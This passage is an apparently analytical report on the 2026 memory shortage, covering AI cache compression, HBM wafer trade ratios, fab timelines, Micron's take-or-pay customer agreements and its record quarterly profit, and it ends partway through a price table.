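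The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further in *Kimi Linear* (2025), replacing the usual mechanism in three out of every four layers with one whose memory stays the same size however long the text is. This reduced the cache by up to 75%, and with a million tokens of text, the model produced tokens up to six times as fast.

None of these methods shrinks the weights, so total memory falls by a smaller percentage than the cache does. For a hundred 8,000-token conversations with Llama 3.1 70B, the 3.5-bit method would reduce the cache from 262 GB to 57 GB, or 78%. Including 71 GB of weights, the total would fall from 333 GB to 128 GB, or 62%. Operators also can't simply multiply the savings from different methods, because compressing the cache with one method leaves less for the next to remove.

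The larger uncertainty is what operators will do with the memory they save. With the 3.5-bit method, a Rubin accelerator has room for about 380 of these conversations instead of 82. An operator with a fixed number of users could buy fewer accelerators. One with more customers than it can serve would fill the extra space, perhaps with longer texts that its users could not afford before. Cloud companies raised their spending plans in 2026, which shows that they had more demand than they could serve. If demand for AI stopped growing, the same techniques would reduce memory orders quite quickly.

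### Whether memory limits the number of AI systems

In March, Micron said that a lack of DRAM and NAND was constraining demand for both AI servers and ordinary ones. Micron profits when people believe this, but the June change in its server forecast supports the claim, because customers were able to build more machines when they put less memory in each one.

AI data centers have the least flexibility with HBM. A cloud company can put less DRAM in an ordinary server, but Nvidia cannot sell a Rubin accelerator without its HBM, so the supply of HBM stacks limits the supply of accelerators. Futurum reports that customers have asked Micron for more HBM than it can deliver through 2028. Those requests may include duplicate orders, so they are a poor measure of how many accelerators will go unbuilt.

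In the spring of 2026, though, a shortage of processors, not memory, held up ordinary servers at the American cloud companies, according to TrendForce. Servers waited on the assembly line for processors, and the companies' DRAM inventories rose gradually between April and June. TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Jul. 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to both the delayed servers and deliberate stockpiling. When Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, it blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies, not a lack of memory chips, according to Fitzgerald.

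TrendForce expects memory to become a tighter limit than processors in 2027, when processors will be easier to get. It estimated from memory makers' first indications to customers that RDIMM supply would grow by only 15–20% that year, far less than shipments of server processors. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of July 22 attributes this to HBM and low-power SOCAMM modules taking a growing share of wafers. If RDIMM supply grows by 18% and processor shipments by, say, 30%, each new processor would get about 9% less RDIMM memory on average. Cloud companies could still install every processor by continuing to use smaller modules, and they could postpone the problem by drawing on the stocks they built up in 2026. For ordinary servers, a memory shortage therefore reduces what each machine can do long before it stops companies from building more.

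## Why supply grows slowly

Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a mid-20s percentage in calendar 2026, according to 鲍. It expects growth of only a low-20s percentage in each of the following two years, according to 杨 in *美光Q4营收增近四倍、Q1指引超预期*. NAND shipments would grow by a low-20s percentage in 2026 and a mid-20s percentage a year after that. DRAM shipments would grow slightly more slowly in the two years when Micron expects the shortage to worsen, even though the company is roughly doubling its capital spending.

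Denser chips and extra wafers both take years to arrive. Mark Murphy explained on Micron's June call with analysts that new nodes add fewer bits than they used to, HBM uses more and more wafers, and adding wafers requires new factories.

### Smaller gains from each node

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor fills and empties. Engineers have to shrink both parts to fit more cells on a wafer. But the capacitor must still hold enough charge for the chip to distinguish a 1 from a 0, so a narrower capacitor has to be taller, and tall, thin structures are hard to make without defects. The finest patterns also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. NAND makers add bits mainly by stacking more layers of cells, and each extra layer adds to the time needed to process a wafer.

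A memory maker also can't convert all its fabs to a new node at once. If a node fits 35% more bits on a wafer, as Micron's did in 2022, and the conversion takes three years, output per wafer rises by about 11% a year. The table shows how many more wafers the industry would then need each year to ship 22% more bits, roughly Micron's DRAM forecast.

| Extra bits per wafer from a new node | Yearly gain over a three-year conversion | Yearly growth in wafers needed |
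|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13% | 8% |
| 35% | 11% | 10% |
| 25% | 8% | 13% |
| 15% | 5% | 16% |

When a new node yields 15% more bits instead of 45%, the industry has to add wafers twice as fast. A fab that moves to a newer node also needs more machines and floor space to process the same number of wafers, so some new buildings add little wafer capacity. Micron is expanding its fab in Hiroshima, Japan, to make room for a newer node, according to 鲍.

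Micron's next nodes will come too late to help much in 2027. Its current nodes, 1-gamma for DRAM and G9 for NAND, are already its largest by volume. EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) reports that production on their successors will begin ramping up in the second half of 2027, so most of the extra bits will arrive in 2028 or later. Some new products also reduce the gain, such as the next generation of low-power DRAM, whose larger chips mean fewer bits per wafer (李, *美光：2027年近半资本开支盖厂房*, 2026).

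### Why HBM takes so many wafers

An HBM chip is larger than an ordinary DRAM chip of the same capacity because it needs room for many more data connections. An HBM4 stack has 2,048, while a DDR5 chip has at most 16. The HBM connections run vertically through every chip in the stack, and together with the circuits that drive them, they take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells. In 2023 Micron estimated that an HBM chip was roughly twice the size of a DDR5 chip with the same capacity, which by itself roughly doubles the wafer area per bit.

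Defects add the rest. A speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern is twice as likely to hit a chip that is twice as large. If 90% of DDR5 chips work, only about 81% of chips twice their size will. The maker then has to bond 12 of the working chips into a stack, and a single bad joint can ruin all of them. Suppose each layer has a 97% chance of surviving. The whole stack then has a 69% chance (0.97 multiplied by itself 12 times), and the wafer area needed per usable bit, compared with DDR5, is:

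2 × (0.90 ÷ 0.81) × (1 ÷ 0.69) = 3.2

These yields are illustrative because makers keep the real ones secret, but at such yields a chip only twice as large can need more than three times as many wafers. Yield losses may also explain why taller stacks cost more. At the same 97% yield per layer, only 61% of 16-layer stacks survive, and the chip needs 3.6 times as many wafers.

Micron calls this number the trade ratio, because it is the number of conventional bits a maker gives up for each bit of HBM. Suppose a maker processes 100 wafers, all for conventional DRAM, and each holds one unit of memory. It then moves 10 of them to HBM at a trade ratio of 3 to 1:

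| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 100 units | 90 units | −10% |
| HBM | 0 units | 3.3 units | |
| Total | 100 units | 93.3 units | −6.7% |

The maker runs its fab at the same rate as before but ships 6.7% fewer bits. Buyers of PCs, phones and ordinary servers lose 10% of their memory supply. To restore that supply, the maker would need 10 more wafers and the cleanroom space to process them.

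In June Micron said that the trade ratio increases with every generation of HBM. This can reduce the supply of conventional DRAM even if HBM output doesn't grow. For example, a maker that uses 25 of its 100 wafers for HBM at a ratio of 3 to 1 gets as much memory from them as from 8.3 wafers of conventional DRAM. If the next generation has a ratio of 4 to 1, the same HBM output takes 33 wafers. That leaves 67 wafers for conventional DRAM instead of 75, so conventional output falls by 11%. Micron expects to release a new version of HBM in 2027 and to reach HBM6, two generations after today's HBM4, in 2030.

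Micron limits how far it shifts production towards HBM. Sumit Sadana, then its chief business officer, told analysts in June that the company wants its share of the HBM market to match its share of the overall DRAM market, and intends to keep supplying customers who need other kinds of DRAM. But because the HBM market is growing, maintaining that share still means using more wafers for HBM each year.

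### From building site to finished chips

For years memory makers increased supply mainly by making denser chips and filling space they already had. Gains per wafer are now smaller and more wafers go to HBM, so the industry depends on new cleanrooms. In June Micron attributed slow construction to long lead times worldwide, too few workers in critical trades, complicated regulations and permits, and the need for more electrical infrastructure.

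Micron's New York site shows how long the early stages can take. Micron announced the site in October 2022 and hoped to start building in 2024. In September 2025 it had finished only the first phases of its environmental impact study and was still working with the authorities towards preparing the ground. Chen (2026), in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*, describes the fab as breaking ground ahead of schedule, but this must mean a later schedule than the original. Micron expects its first wafers in 2030, eight years after the announcement.

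Once the building's shell is up, contractors fit out the cleanroom with filtered air, ultrapure water and gas lines, and the chipmaker installs its machines. It has to order many of these machines long in advance, and competitors want the same ones. Then it runs test wafers until enough of the chips work, and large customers test the chips before accepting them. At an industry conference on September 15, Sadana said that an HBM wafer goes through about 2,000 steps in the fab and that customers get the finished product about five months after production starts (赵, *美光高管：存储决定AI上限*).

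This is why Mehrotra warned that a fab's output doesn't become meaningful until a few quarters after production begins. Suppose a fab starts at an eighth of its full output and adds another eighth each quarter. If it starts in July 2027, it makes 9% of a year's full output in 2027 and 56% in 2028. If it starts in October 2028, it makes only 3% before 2029.

Chipmakers can save time by buying an existing building. In January 2026 Micron agreed to buy a fab site with a cleanroom in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker Powerchip. It expects meaningful shipments from there by mid-2027, about a year and a half after the agreement. But few empty cleanrooms of that size are for sale, so other makers can't easily do the same.

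Makers can also convert cleanrooms from one product to another. In June, Micron said suppliers were converting NAND cleanrooms to DRAM, which raises DRAM output sooner than a new fab could. It also slows the growth of NAND supply, which was short as well.

New fabs need blank silicon wafers too, and few companies make them. *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion* (James, 2026) reports that Micron took a $500 million position in the only American plant that makes 300 mm wafers, the size memory makers use, and signed a 10-year supply deal with its owner, GlobalWafers. The financing and the contract met the conditions that GlobalWafers' chief executive had publicly set for expanding the plant. A memory maker short of cleanroom space does not need extra blank wafers yet, but Micron evidently wants to have enough when its new fabs open.

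### Micron's schedule

The table lists the dates Mehrotra gave on September 30 for all of Micron's main projects. The last column is a rough estimate of when each site will begin meaningful shipments, allowing three quarters after first output. I added no allowance for Tongluo because Micron's date already refers to meaningful shipments.

| Site | Product | First output | Significant output |
|---|---|---|---|
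| Singapore, packaging | HBM | early 2027 | late 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | mid-2027 | mid-2027 |
| Idaho 1 | DRAM | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| Singapore, new fab | NAND | second half of 2028 | mid-2029 |
| Idaho 2 | DRAM | end of 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM | end of 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| New York 1 | DRAM | 2030 | 2031 |

The Singapore packaging plant will stack and assemble HBM from chips made elsewhere, so it won't increase wafer output. That leaves Tongluo and Idaho 1 as the only sites that can add much DRAM before 2029.

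Some of these dates have moved earlier. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from Idaho 1 in the second half of 2027 and described Idaho 2 only as capacity for "beyond 2028". Despite the strong incentive of a year of very high prices, Micron has brought the first fab forward by a few months at most.

In a more recent report, written in early December about a UBS investor event, 李 says Micron's managers expected Idaho 2 and Hiroshima to start production even earlier, in mid-2028. This is probably a mistake, at least for Hiroshima. *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (EconoTimes, 2026), from late November, reports that Micron plans to move equipment into the new Hiroshima factory in the second half of 2028. A fab can't make chips before its machines arrive, and even the end of 2028 would be a fast start. Idaho 2 is less clear, but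 even if it starts in mid-2028, it would contribute little that year.

Sadana's summary in September roughly matched the table. He expected meaningful new supply to begin arriving in 2028, with stronger growth in the years after. Micron then had about 20 expansion projects under way in the United States, Taiwan, Japan and Singapore.

### What the money buys

Micron has repeatedly raised its investment plans. It spent a little over $13 billion in fiscal 2025, and in December 2025 it planned to spend about $20 billion in fiscal 2026. Three months later it raised the plan to more than $25 billion, above the $22.4 billion analysts expected, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). It also said at that time that spending would rise by at least another $10 billion in fiscal 2027. By mid-September, Sadana was talking about more than $45 billion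 for that year.

The September 30 guidance implies an even higher figure. According to 杨, Micron expects to spend $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, including about $11.5 billion between September and November 2026, and more than $25 billion in the second half. The total would exceed $50 billion, and analysts' average estimate is about $55 billion, according to 李. By comparison, Micron (2026) reported capital spending of $7.1 billion for March to May 2026.

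Much of this spending will produce no memory for two years or more. Until 2024 Micron spent most of its capital budget on equipment. 李 reports that buildings took about a third of the budget in fiscal 2026 and will take nearly half in fiscal 2027. If the total rises from about $26 billion to $55 billion, construction spending would roughly triple, from about $9 billion to $26 billion, while equipment spending would grow by about two-thirds. Micron told investors that the extra construction was meant to bring capacity forward in the second half of 2028 and afterwards.

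Micron plans to put up the buildings first and install machines in stages, as demand requires. Buildings take the longest, so having them ready shortens the wait when customers want more memory. Micron can also leave part of a finished cleanroom empty if demand weakens. It aims to keep its share of the industry's bits steady, so it has little reason to fill the space faster than its competitors fill theirs. Whether makers are holding back supply depends more on their profits than on their building schedules. Customers who sign long contracts pay deposits, which reduces the risk of building.

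The longer-term plans are larger but contain little information about this shortage. In July, Micron raised its planned American investment from $200 billion to more than $250 billion through 2035, aiming to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States.

### Samsung, SK hynix, Kioxia and Sandisk

Micron makes only about a fifth of the world's DRAM by revenue, so its competitors' fabs matter more to supply than its own. SK hynix is the furthest ahead in building new ones. It opened the cleanroom of M15X, a new fab at Cheongju in South Korea, in October 2025 and planned to start processing wafers for HBM there in early 2026. In January 2026 it also moved up the opening of the first fab in its new complex at Yongin from May 2027 to February 2027. If Yongin ramps up as gradually as Mehrotra expects of new fabs, it will start to add noticeably to supply around the end of 2027 and could add a good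 deal in 2028. But SK hynix is the largest HBM maker, and any new wafers it uses for HBM will yield at most a third as many bits as wafers used for ordinary DRAM.

Samsung has the most DRAM capacity. In November 2025 it decided to resume construction of its next big fab, P5, the fifth at its Pyeongtaek site, and planned to start operating it in 2028. P5 could produce meaningful output by that autumn if it starts in January, but almost nothing that year if it starts in the second half. Before then, Samsung can finish equipping P4, the previous fab on the site, and convert older lines to newer nodes.

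The Japanese maker Kioxia and its American partner Sandisk share the output of their joint NAND fabs in Japan. Their newest building, Fab2 at Kitakami, began operating in September 2025, and they expected significant output from the first half of 2026. Because the building is already up, they can add machines in stages without waiting for construction. This may be one reason Micron expects NAND supply to grow slightly faster than DRAM supply in 2027 and 2028.

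### Chinese makers and export controls

CXMT has been expanding much faster than the industry. If its prices rose four- to fivefold in the year to July–September 2026, as other makers' did, its sevenfold revenue growth means it shipped 40% to 75% more bits. In December 2025 it applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, on the Shanghai stock exchange to upgrade its production lines and develop new technology. That is less than half of what Micron plans to spend in one quarter, but CXMT also has its profits and government support to draw on.

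In September 2025, the Chinese NAND maker YMTC set up a company with 20.7 billion yuan of capital for its third fab in Wuhan, and plans to start production there in 2027. If the fab starts on schedule, it could add a meaningful amount of NAND in 2028.

American export controls limit the kind of memory these companies can make more than their ability to expand. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses for chipmaking tools that go to Chinese fabs making advanced DRAM, or NAND with 128 or more layers. It added YMTC to its trade blacklist two months later. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China. Without them, CXMT has to print its finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes more steps and more equipment per wafer. It can therefore make more wafers more easily than it can fit more bits on each one, and its chips will probably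 fall further behind those of other makers with each node.

In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of HBM to China. The rule doesn't directly reduce the world's supply, but it gives CXMT a reason to make HBM for Chinese AI companies. Doing so leaves CXMT fewer wafers for phone and server memory, and it probably has to give up more of that memory per gigabyte of HBM than makers with more experience of stacking chips.

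The controls also affect the Korean makers. Samsung makes NAND at Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM at Wuxi and NAND at Dalian. Both companies had standing American permission to bring tools into these fabs, but at the end of 2025 the United States replaced it with annual approval for 2026. A company that doesn't know whether it can import tools next year will hesitate to plan a large expansion in China, so both are building most of their new capacity in Korea.

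CXMT could still supply a noticeable part of the industry's growth. If it makes 9% of the world's DRAM bits, equal to its share of revenue, and increases output by 50% a year, then for every 100 units the industry ships in 2026, CXMT's output would rise from 9 units to 20 by 2028. If total supply grows as Micron forecasts, the other makers would need to add only 38 units over those two years, or about 19% a year. Most of CXMT's chips go to Chinese customers, but those customers buy fewer from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as a result, which leaves more for other buyers.

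### How much can arrive before 2029

If DRAM bit shipments grew 22% a year, they would be about 49% higher in 2028 than in 2026. NAND shipments, growing 25% a year, would rise 56%. Much of this growth would come from existing fabs moving to newer nodes, and most of the rest from sites that open by the end of 2027, such as Tongluo, Idaho 1, M15X and Yongin. Fabs that open in the second half of 2028 will add to supply in 2029 and 2030.

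Micron's forecast may be too low. In December 2025 it expected its own bit shipments to grow by about 20% in 2026. By September it expected the industry's DRAM bits to grow by a mid-20s percentage and its own supply to grow at about the same rate, even though it had opened no large new fab in between. Under pressure, makers got a few more percentage points of growth from their existing factories, and they might do so again. If DRAM grew by 27% a year instead of 22%, the industry would ship 61% more bits in 2028 than in 2026, and the 2028 total would be about 8% higher than under Micron's forecast.

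Even that would do little for customers if the shortage is as large as Micron describes. With a third of demand unmet in 2026, supply growing 27% a year would catch up by 2028 only if demand grew by less than 4% a year. In late November Kota Nosaka, the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were receiving only about half of the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes. Unless many of those requests were duplicates, 27% annual growth would still leave supply in 2028 below what customers wanted in 2026.

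Output could rise faster before 2029 if makers needed fewer wafers for HBM. A maker with 25 of its 100 wafers on HBM ships 83 units of memory and would ship 100 if it moved them all back to conventional DRAM, a gain of 20% with no new cleanroom. The makers won't do this while AI companies keep buying HBM. If those companies cut their orders, a large amount of conventional memory could reach the market well before the new fabs reach full production, which is one way the shortage could turn into a glut.

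## Contracts that reserve memory years ahead

Micron is paying now for fabs that will not add much memory until 2028, and the shortage may be over before they earn back their cost. To share that risk with its customers, it has begun selling memory up to five years ahead under what it calls strategic customer agreements. Each requires the customer to buy a set amount every year, and most of the large ones also limit how far the price can move. Micron (2026) announced its first five-year agreement in March and had signed 16 agreements by June 24.

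An ordinary memory contract leaves the buyer much freer, because a company whose own sales disappoint can simply order less the next quarter.

### The terms

Mehrotra said on Micron's June call that agreements with the car industry generally last three years, while the others typically run for five, from 2026 to the end of 2030. All of them are take-or-pay, and no clause allows customers to cancel. On a follow-up call the same day, Sadana told analysts that customers owe the price times the volume "whether they want to purchase these bits or not".

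In the largest agreements, the two sides still negotiate prices every quarter according to market conditions, but within a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling for existing products is the market price from April to June 2026. Micron keeps the floor secret, though Mehrotra said Micron's gross margin at that price would be well above the best quarter of any earlier cycle. Analysts on the call put that earlier peak in the low-60-percent range. A few agreements, which account for a modest share of the revenue, have fixed prices or simply follow the market.

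The price ceiling does not cover products that come out later. DDR6, LPDDR6 and new generations of HBM will cost more than the products they replace, by a premium the two sides have yet to negotiate. This matters over five years because a cloud company building servers in 2030 will probably not want 2026 chips. It has secured a volume of memory for 2030, but it knows the maximum price only for products it may no longer need.

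Customers also put up money, most of it cash that Micron holds as a deposit and returns on an agreed schedule, mainly in the second half of the term. The deposit doesn't pay for any memory. If a customer fails to buy what it promised, Micron can deduct from the deposit, and the customer still owes the rest.

A deposit differs from the prepayments that memory makers took before, which shrank with every delivery. The maker holds the full deposit until the schedule provides for a reduction. In 2005 Apple agreed to pay five makers, including Micron, $1.25 billion in advance for flash memory, and used up that credit as it bought chips. Micron's more recent prepayments worked the same way. It recognized $778 million of revenue in fiscal 2025 from shipments against prepayments and similar obligations, according to edgar.tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities* (2025), which reproduces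 part of the company's annual filing.

Micron can spend its customers' cash deposits as it likes. The deposits it had arranged by June came to about $18 billion, two-thirds of what it then planned to invest in fiscal 2026. In effect, customers are lending Micron part of the money for its new fabs.

### What the $100 billion and the $22 billion measure

The $100 billion is the least that customers must pay over the remaining years of the agreements, or what S&P Global (2026) describes as minimum contractually enforceable revenue. Accountants call it "remaining performance obligations", and Micron calculates it by multiplying each contract's minimum volume by its minimum price. It covers 14 of the 16 agreements. The other two presumably have no fixed or minimum price.

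When its fiscal quarter ended on May 28, Micron had a little over $5 billion of such obligations, mostly from small agreements with the car industry. It therefore signed the other $95 billion or so within the next four weeks.

The $22 billion is security, not revenue, so adding it to the $100 billion would be a mistake. About $18 billion of it is cash deposits, and about $4 billion is letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if the customer doesn't. Micron had received a little over $400 million of the deposits by the end of May and expected about $10 billion more between June and August, with some $7.5 billion to come later. Fortune incorrectly reported that Micron had already collected the full $18 billion.

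Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, pointed out on the call that $100 billion over five years is about $20 billion a year. Micron had just forecast revenue of $50 billion for one quarter, so the guaranteed amount was roughly a tenth of its sales at that rate. Mehrotra replied that the agreements covered about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and 30% of its NAND, or about 25% of its revenue, and that he expected to earn far more from them than the minimum.

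Both men were right, and the difference between their figures shows how much risk the contracts leave with Micron. At the sales rate of mid-2026, a quarter of Micron's revenue is $50 billion a year. The contracts guarantee only $20 billion to $22 billion a year, depending on whether the $100 billion is spread over five years or over the four and a half that remained, so Micron's revenue from these customers could fall by more than half without anyone breaking a contract.

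Micron wants agreements like these to cover half of its revenue or more. About 40% of revenue would then come from contracts with a fixed price, or with a ceiling close to the market price of spring 2026. Sadana expected the deposits to grow substantially too. If they grew in proportion to the revenue covered, they would total more than $40 billion.

### Who has signed, and what is left for others

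Micron hasn't named the 16 customers. Four are very large, three are medium-sized and nine are smaller companies from the car industry. Fortune calls all four of the largest "hyperscalers", the industry's word for the biggest cloud companies. Micron said only that "some hyperscalers" had signed and that its customers came from the data center, consumer and car markets, so one of the four may well be a phone or PC maker. Micron also said the hyperscalers' contracts cover HBM where they need it.

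The car companies bring in little money, but they have an unusual need for certainty. A carmaker that receives 70% of the memory it needs can finish at most 70% of its cars. Sadana said that a shortfall of that size would be catastrophic for the industry. He said Micron tries to limit the shortage for cars, defense, aerospace and medical equipment, though these customers don't get everything they want. Some other customers receive only a fraction of what they ask for.

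Even a five-year agreement still leaves the company that signs it short of memory. Sadana told analysts that the contracts provide less memory than customers wanted, and that Micron's negotiators spent much of their time explaining that they could offer no more.

By September 30 Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output, as Swain reports, much of it under these take-or-pay contracts. The agreements signed by June covered only about a fifth of its DRAM and a third of its NAND. The rest of the 75% must come from later agreements, from separate HBM deals and from ordinary volume commitments, which may be easier to escape. The figure refers to output, not revenue, and a customer can have a firm claim on memory for 2027 without knowing what it will pay.

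Companies without a commitment share what remains, which is less than a quarter of Micron's 2027 output. They also bear most of the effect when output differs from the plan. Suppose Micron plans to make 100 units of memory and has promised 75. If a power failure or a slow start at a new fab cuts output by 10 units, and Micron keeps its promises in full, the uncommitted supply falls 40%, from 25 units to 15. If Micron's engineers instead find extra output, as they did in 2026 when output grew faster than the company had forecast, 5 more units would raise the uncommitted supply by a fifth.

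These companies, and buyers of new products, also pay any price increase above the contracts' ceilings. A small manufacturer that buys by the quarter is therefore less certain of both supply and price than the cloud company it competes with for chips.

By the end of September, most of Micron's talks with customers were about 2028, so customers may reserve much of the new fabs' output before production begins. That would leave less for buyers who are waiting for the fabs to open before seeking a better deal.

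### If the price halves

On the June call, Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, told Mehrotra that a server module with 64 GB of DRAM sold for about $1,500, and that a price of about $700 would give Micron the same gross margin as at its previous peak. Mehrotra would not discuss prices, but repeated that margins at the floor price would be well above that peak. Sankar's figures imply that a module costs about $266 to make, so a 70% margin would put the floor price near $900.

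The table shows the yearly bill under either floor for a hypothetical customer that has agreed to buy a million of these modules a year, with a ceiling of $1,500. These would be the bills if the quarterly negotiations followed the market exactly.

| Market price of a module | Cost of a million on the market | Bill with a $700 floor | Bill with a $900 floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
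| $1,500 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $750 | $750 million | $750 million | $900 million |
| $500 | $500 million | $700 million | $900 million |

If the market price halves to $750, a $700 floor has no effect, and Micron's revenue from the contract halves. With a $900 floor, the customer pays $150 million more than the market price for the modules. Micron still receives 40% less than before, and its gross profit on the contract falls by about half, from $1.23 billion to $634 million.

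The customer is worse off if it also needs fewer modules, which is likely because falling demand is one of the main reasons prices halve. If it can use only 600,000, those would cost $450 million on the market, but it still owes Micron $900 million. It must then store the other 400,000 modules or, if the contract allows, resell them at a low price.

At that point the customer would probably ask for new terms before considering default. It could ask to move some of this year's volume into 2031, to take a newer product instead, or to pay less now in return for a longer contract. Micron would have reason to agree, because the same customer buys other memory outside the contract and will decide whose HBM goes into its next generation of machines. Samsung and SK hynix, with new fabs to fill, would want that business.

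A customer that refused to pay would first lose the deposit it had put up as security. In June the $22 billion in security equaled 22% of the guaranteed revenue, or about one year of minimum purchases. At the same rate, a five-year contract for a million modules a year at $900 each would carry a deposit of about $1 billion. If the market price were $750, paying the floor price for all five years would cost the customer $750 million more than buying elsewhere. That is less than the deposit, so the customer would keep to the contract even if it had nothing else to lose. At $500, the extra cost would be $400 million a year and would exceed the deposit in less than three years. From then on, the contract would depend on whether Micron was willing to sue and whether the customer could pay.

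### How firm the agreements are

Micron's earlier long-term agreements did not hold up well. In 2021 it said that such agreements covered more than three-quarters of its revenue, up from about a tenth five years earlier. They generally set a volume for the year and left the price open. When customers had too many chips in 2022, they cut their orders despite the agreements. So a large committed share, like the 75% for 2027, is weak evidence by itself that customers will buy what they committed to.

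In March Micron told investors that its new agreements, unlike its earlier ones, contain specific commitments over several years. In its June results release, the company predicted that these agreements would make its performance significantly more durable and predictable. There is a good case for this, because the old agreements had no floor price and usually no deposit, and a customer that ignored one faced little consequence.

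The contract volumes also leave room for demand to fall. If a customer wanted 150 units and Micron would promise only 100, its needs can fall by a third before the contract forces it to buy anything it can't use. There is less room if the customer has also signed with other makers. Cloud companies have multiyear agreements across the industry, and in 2026 the NAND maker Sandisk has been moving its customers to similar contracts with financial commitments. A company that reserved two-thirds of its needs from one maker and a third from another would have to buy memory it can't use if its needs fell at all.

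The solar industry used contracts of this kind during its own silicon shortage in the mid-2000s, with mixed results. Makers of polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells, signed long take-or-pay contracts with advance payments. The spot price then fell from more than $400 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $20 by the end of 2012, and many buyers renegotiated. Hemlock Semiconductor, a producer in Michigan, sued to enforce its contract with a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld and won a judgment of about $793 million in 2016, but the buyer didn't have the money to pay it. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

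Micron's largest customers are in much better financial shape than SolarWorld was. A cloud company that invests $200 billion a year can afford to overpay for memory and would find it hard to argue otherwise in court. The small car suppliers are more likely to become insolvent, but they account for only a few billion dollars of the total. Micron listed default by its business partners among its risks before it signed any of these contracts.

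Renegotiation is the more serious concern. Customers signed when they had few alternatives, and Futurum describes Micron as using tight supply to push a different commercial model. Customers will have more bargaining power when memory is plentiful, and Micron could choose to loosen the terms despite the take-or-pay clauses. Strictly enforcing every contract in 2029 could cause Micron to lose its best customers in 2031.

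Micron returns most of its customers' deposits in the second half of the agreements, from about the middle of 2028 to the end of 2030. Its fabs in Idaho, Hiroshima and Singapore are due to reach significant output in those years, and competitors are also adding capacity. If this produces a glut, Micron will already have returned much of the money meant to hold customers to their agreements.

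## How the shortage produced Micron's record profit

Micron designed its long-term contracts to protect it when memory prices fall. Prices were still rising from June to August 2026, and Micron had the most profitable quarter in its history. It made a net profit of $37.70 billion, or $32.87 a share, according to dpa-AFX's *Micron Technology Profit Climbs In Q4* (2026). That profit was slightly more than its revenue for all of fiscal 2025.

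### The reported quarter and the next one

For the next quarter, September to November 2026, Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion and a gross margin of 86.25%. That implies a gross profit of about $53 billion, before research, overheads and tax. Some accounts of the September 30 results mistakenly report this margin and profit as already achieved.

For the quarter just ended, Micron reported revenue of $54.23 billion and an adjusted gross margin of 87.0%, a record. Its guidance for the next quarter was for a slightly lower margin, as 박 (2026) points out in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. "Adjusted" figures leave out employees' pay in shares and some unusual costs. The table uses adjusted figures throughout and, for the next quarter, shows the middle of each range Micron gave.

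| | June–August 2026 (reported) | September–November 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $54.2 billion | $61.5 billion |
| Gross margin | 87.0% | 86.25% |
| Gross profit | $47.2 billion | $53.0 billion |
| Net income | $38.4 billion | about $43.9 billion |
| Earnings per share | $33.42 | $38.15 |

Micron did not forecast net income directly. The $43.9 billion is $38.15 a share multiplied by about 1.15 billion shares, the number Micron used in June. At the 15% tax rate Micron also gave in June, that net income would require $51.6 billion before tax, leaving $1.4 billion of the gross profit to cover operating expenses net of interest income. That looks low next to the $2.57 billion of adjusted operating expenses that 鲍 reports for June to August. Micron may expect to spend less or to pay a little less tax. A 14% rate would leave $2.0 billion for expenses.

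The reported quarter also ran a week longer than usual, from May 29 to September 3, because fiscal 2026 had 53 weeks. The extra week makes growth look faster in that quarter and slower in the next. Revenue rose 31% from the previous quarter, but average weekly revenue rose only 21%. The guidance implies a further 13% rise in revenue, or 22% in average weekly revenue, so Micron expected sales to keep growing at about the same pace.

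Micron's cash flow was also a record. Operations brought in $44.0 billion, and $33.2 billion was left after capital spending. These figures exclude customers' deposits, because Micron has to return them. 鲍 reports that Micron's long-term liabilities under customer contracts, presumably mostly deposits, rose from $568 million to $12.9 billion during the quarter.

### From prices to margins

A memory chip costs about the same to make regardless of its selling price, so nearly all of a price increase becomes profit. Between the winter and spring quarters of fiscal 2026, Micron's revenue rose by $17.6 billion, while its cost of goods sold rose by only $0.3 billion, according to Micron (2026).

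From June to August 2025, Micron's adjusted gross margin was 45.7%, so $100 of memory cost $54.30 to make. The table shows how the margin grows if the price rises and that cost stays the same.

| Price of the same memory | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $46 | 45.7% |
| $200 | $146 | 72.9% |
| $300 | $246 | 81.9% |
| $418 | $364 | 87.0% |
| $500 | $446 | 89.1% |

A margin of 87.0% requires a price about 4.2 times the old level (0.543 ÷ 0.130). Margins this high change slowly as prices rise or fall. Going from $300 to $418 adds only five percentage points, although gross profit rises by almost half. If prices halved from their summer 2026 level and costs stayed the same, Micron's gross margin would still be 74%, above the peak of any earlier boom.

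Micron's revenue grew 4.8-fold over the same year. If prices rose 4.2-fold, the rest of the growth came from selling about 15% more memory, and half of that increase came from the extra week.

This estimate's weak point is its assumption that the cost per bit did not change. Newer nodes lower that cost, while HBM raises it. If the cost per bit fell by 10%, prices rose to only about 3.8 times their earlier level and Micron sold 27% more memory. If it rose by 10%, prices rose to 4.6 times their earlier level and volume barely grew.

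Micron's own statements about prices provide a check. It gives the change in each quarter, though only in phrases such as "high teens".

| Quarter | Rise in DRAM price | Rise in NAND price |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | about 20% | mid-teens |
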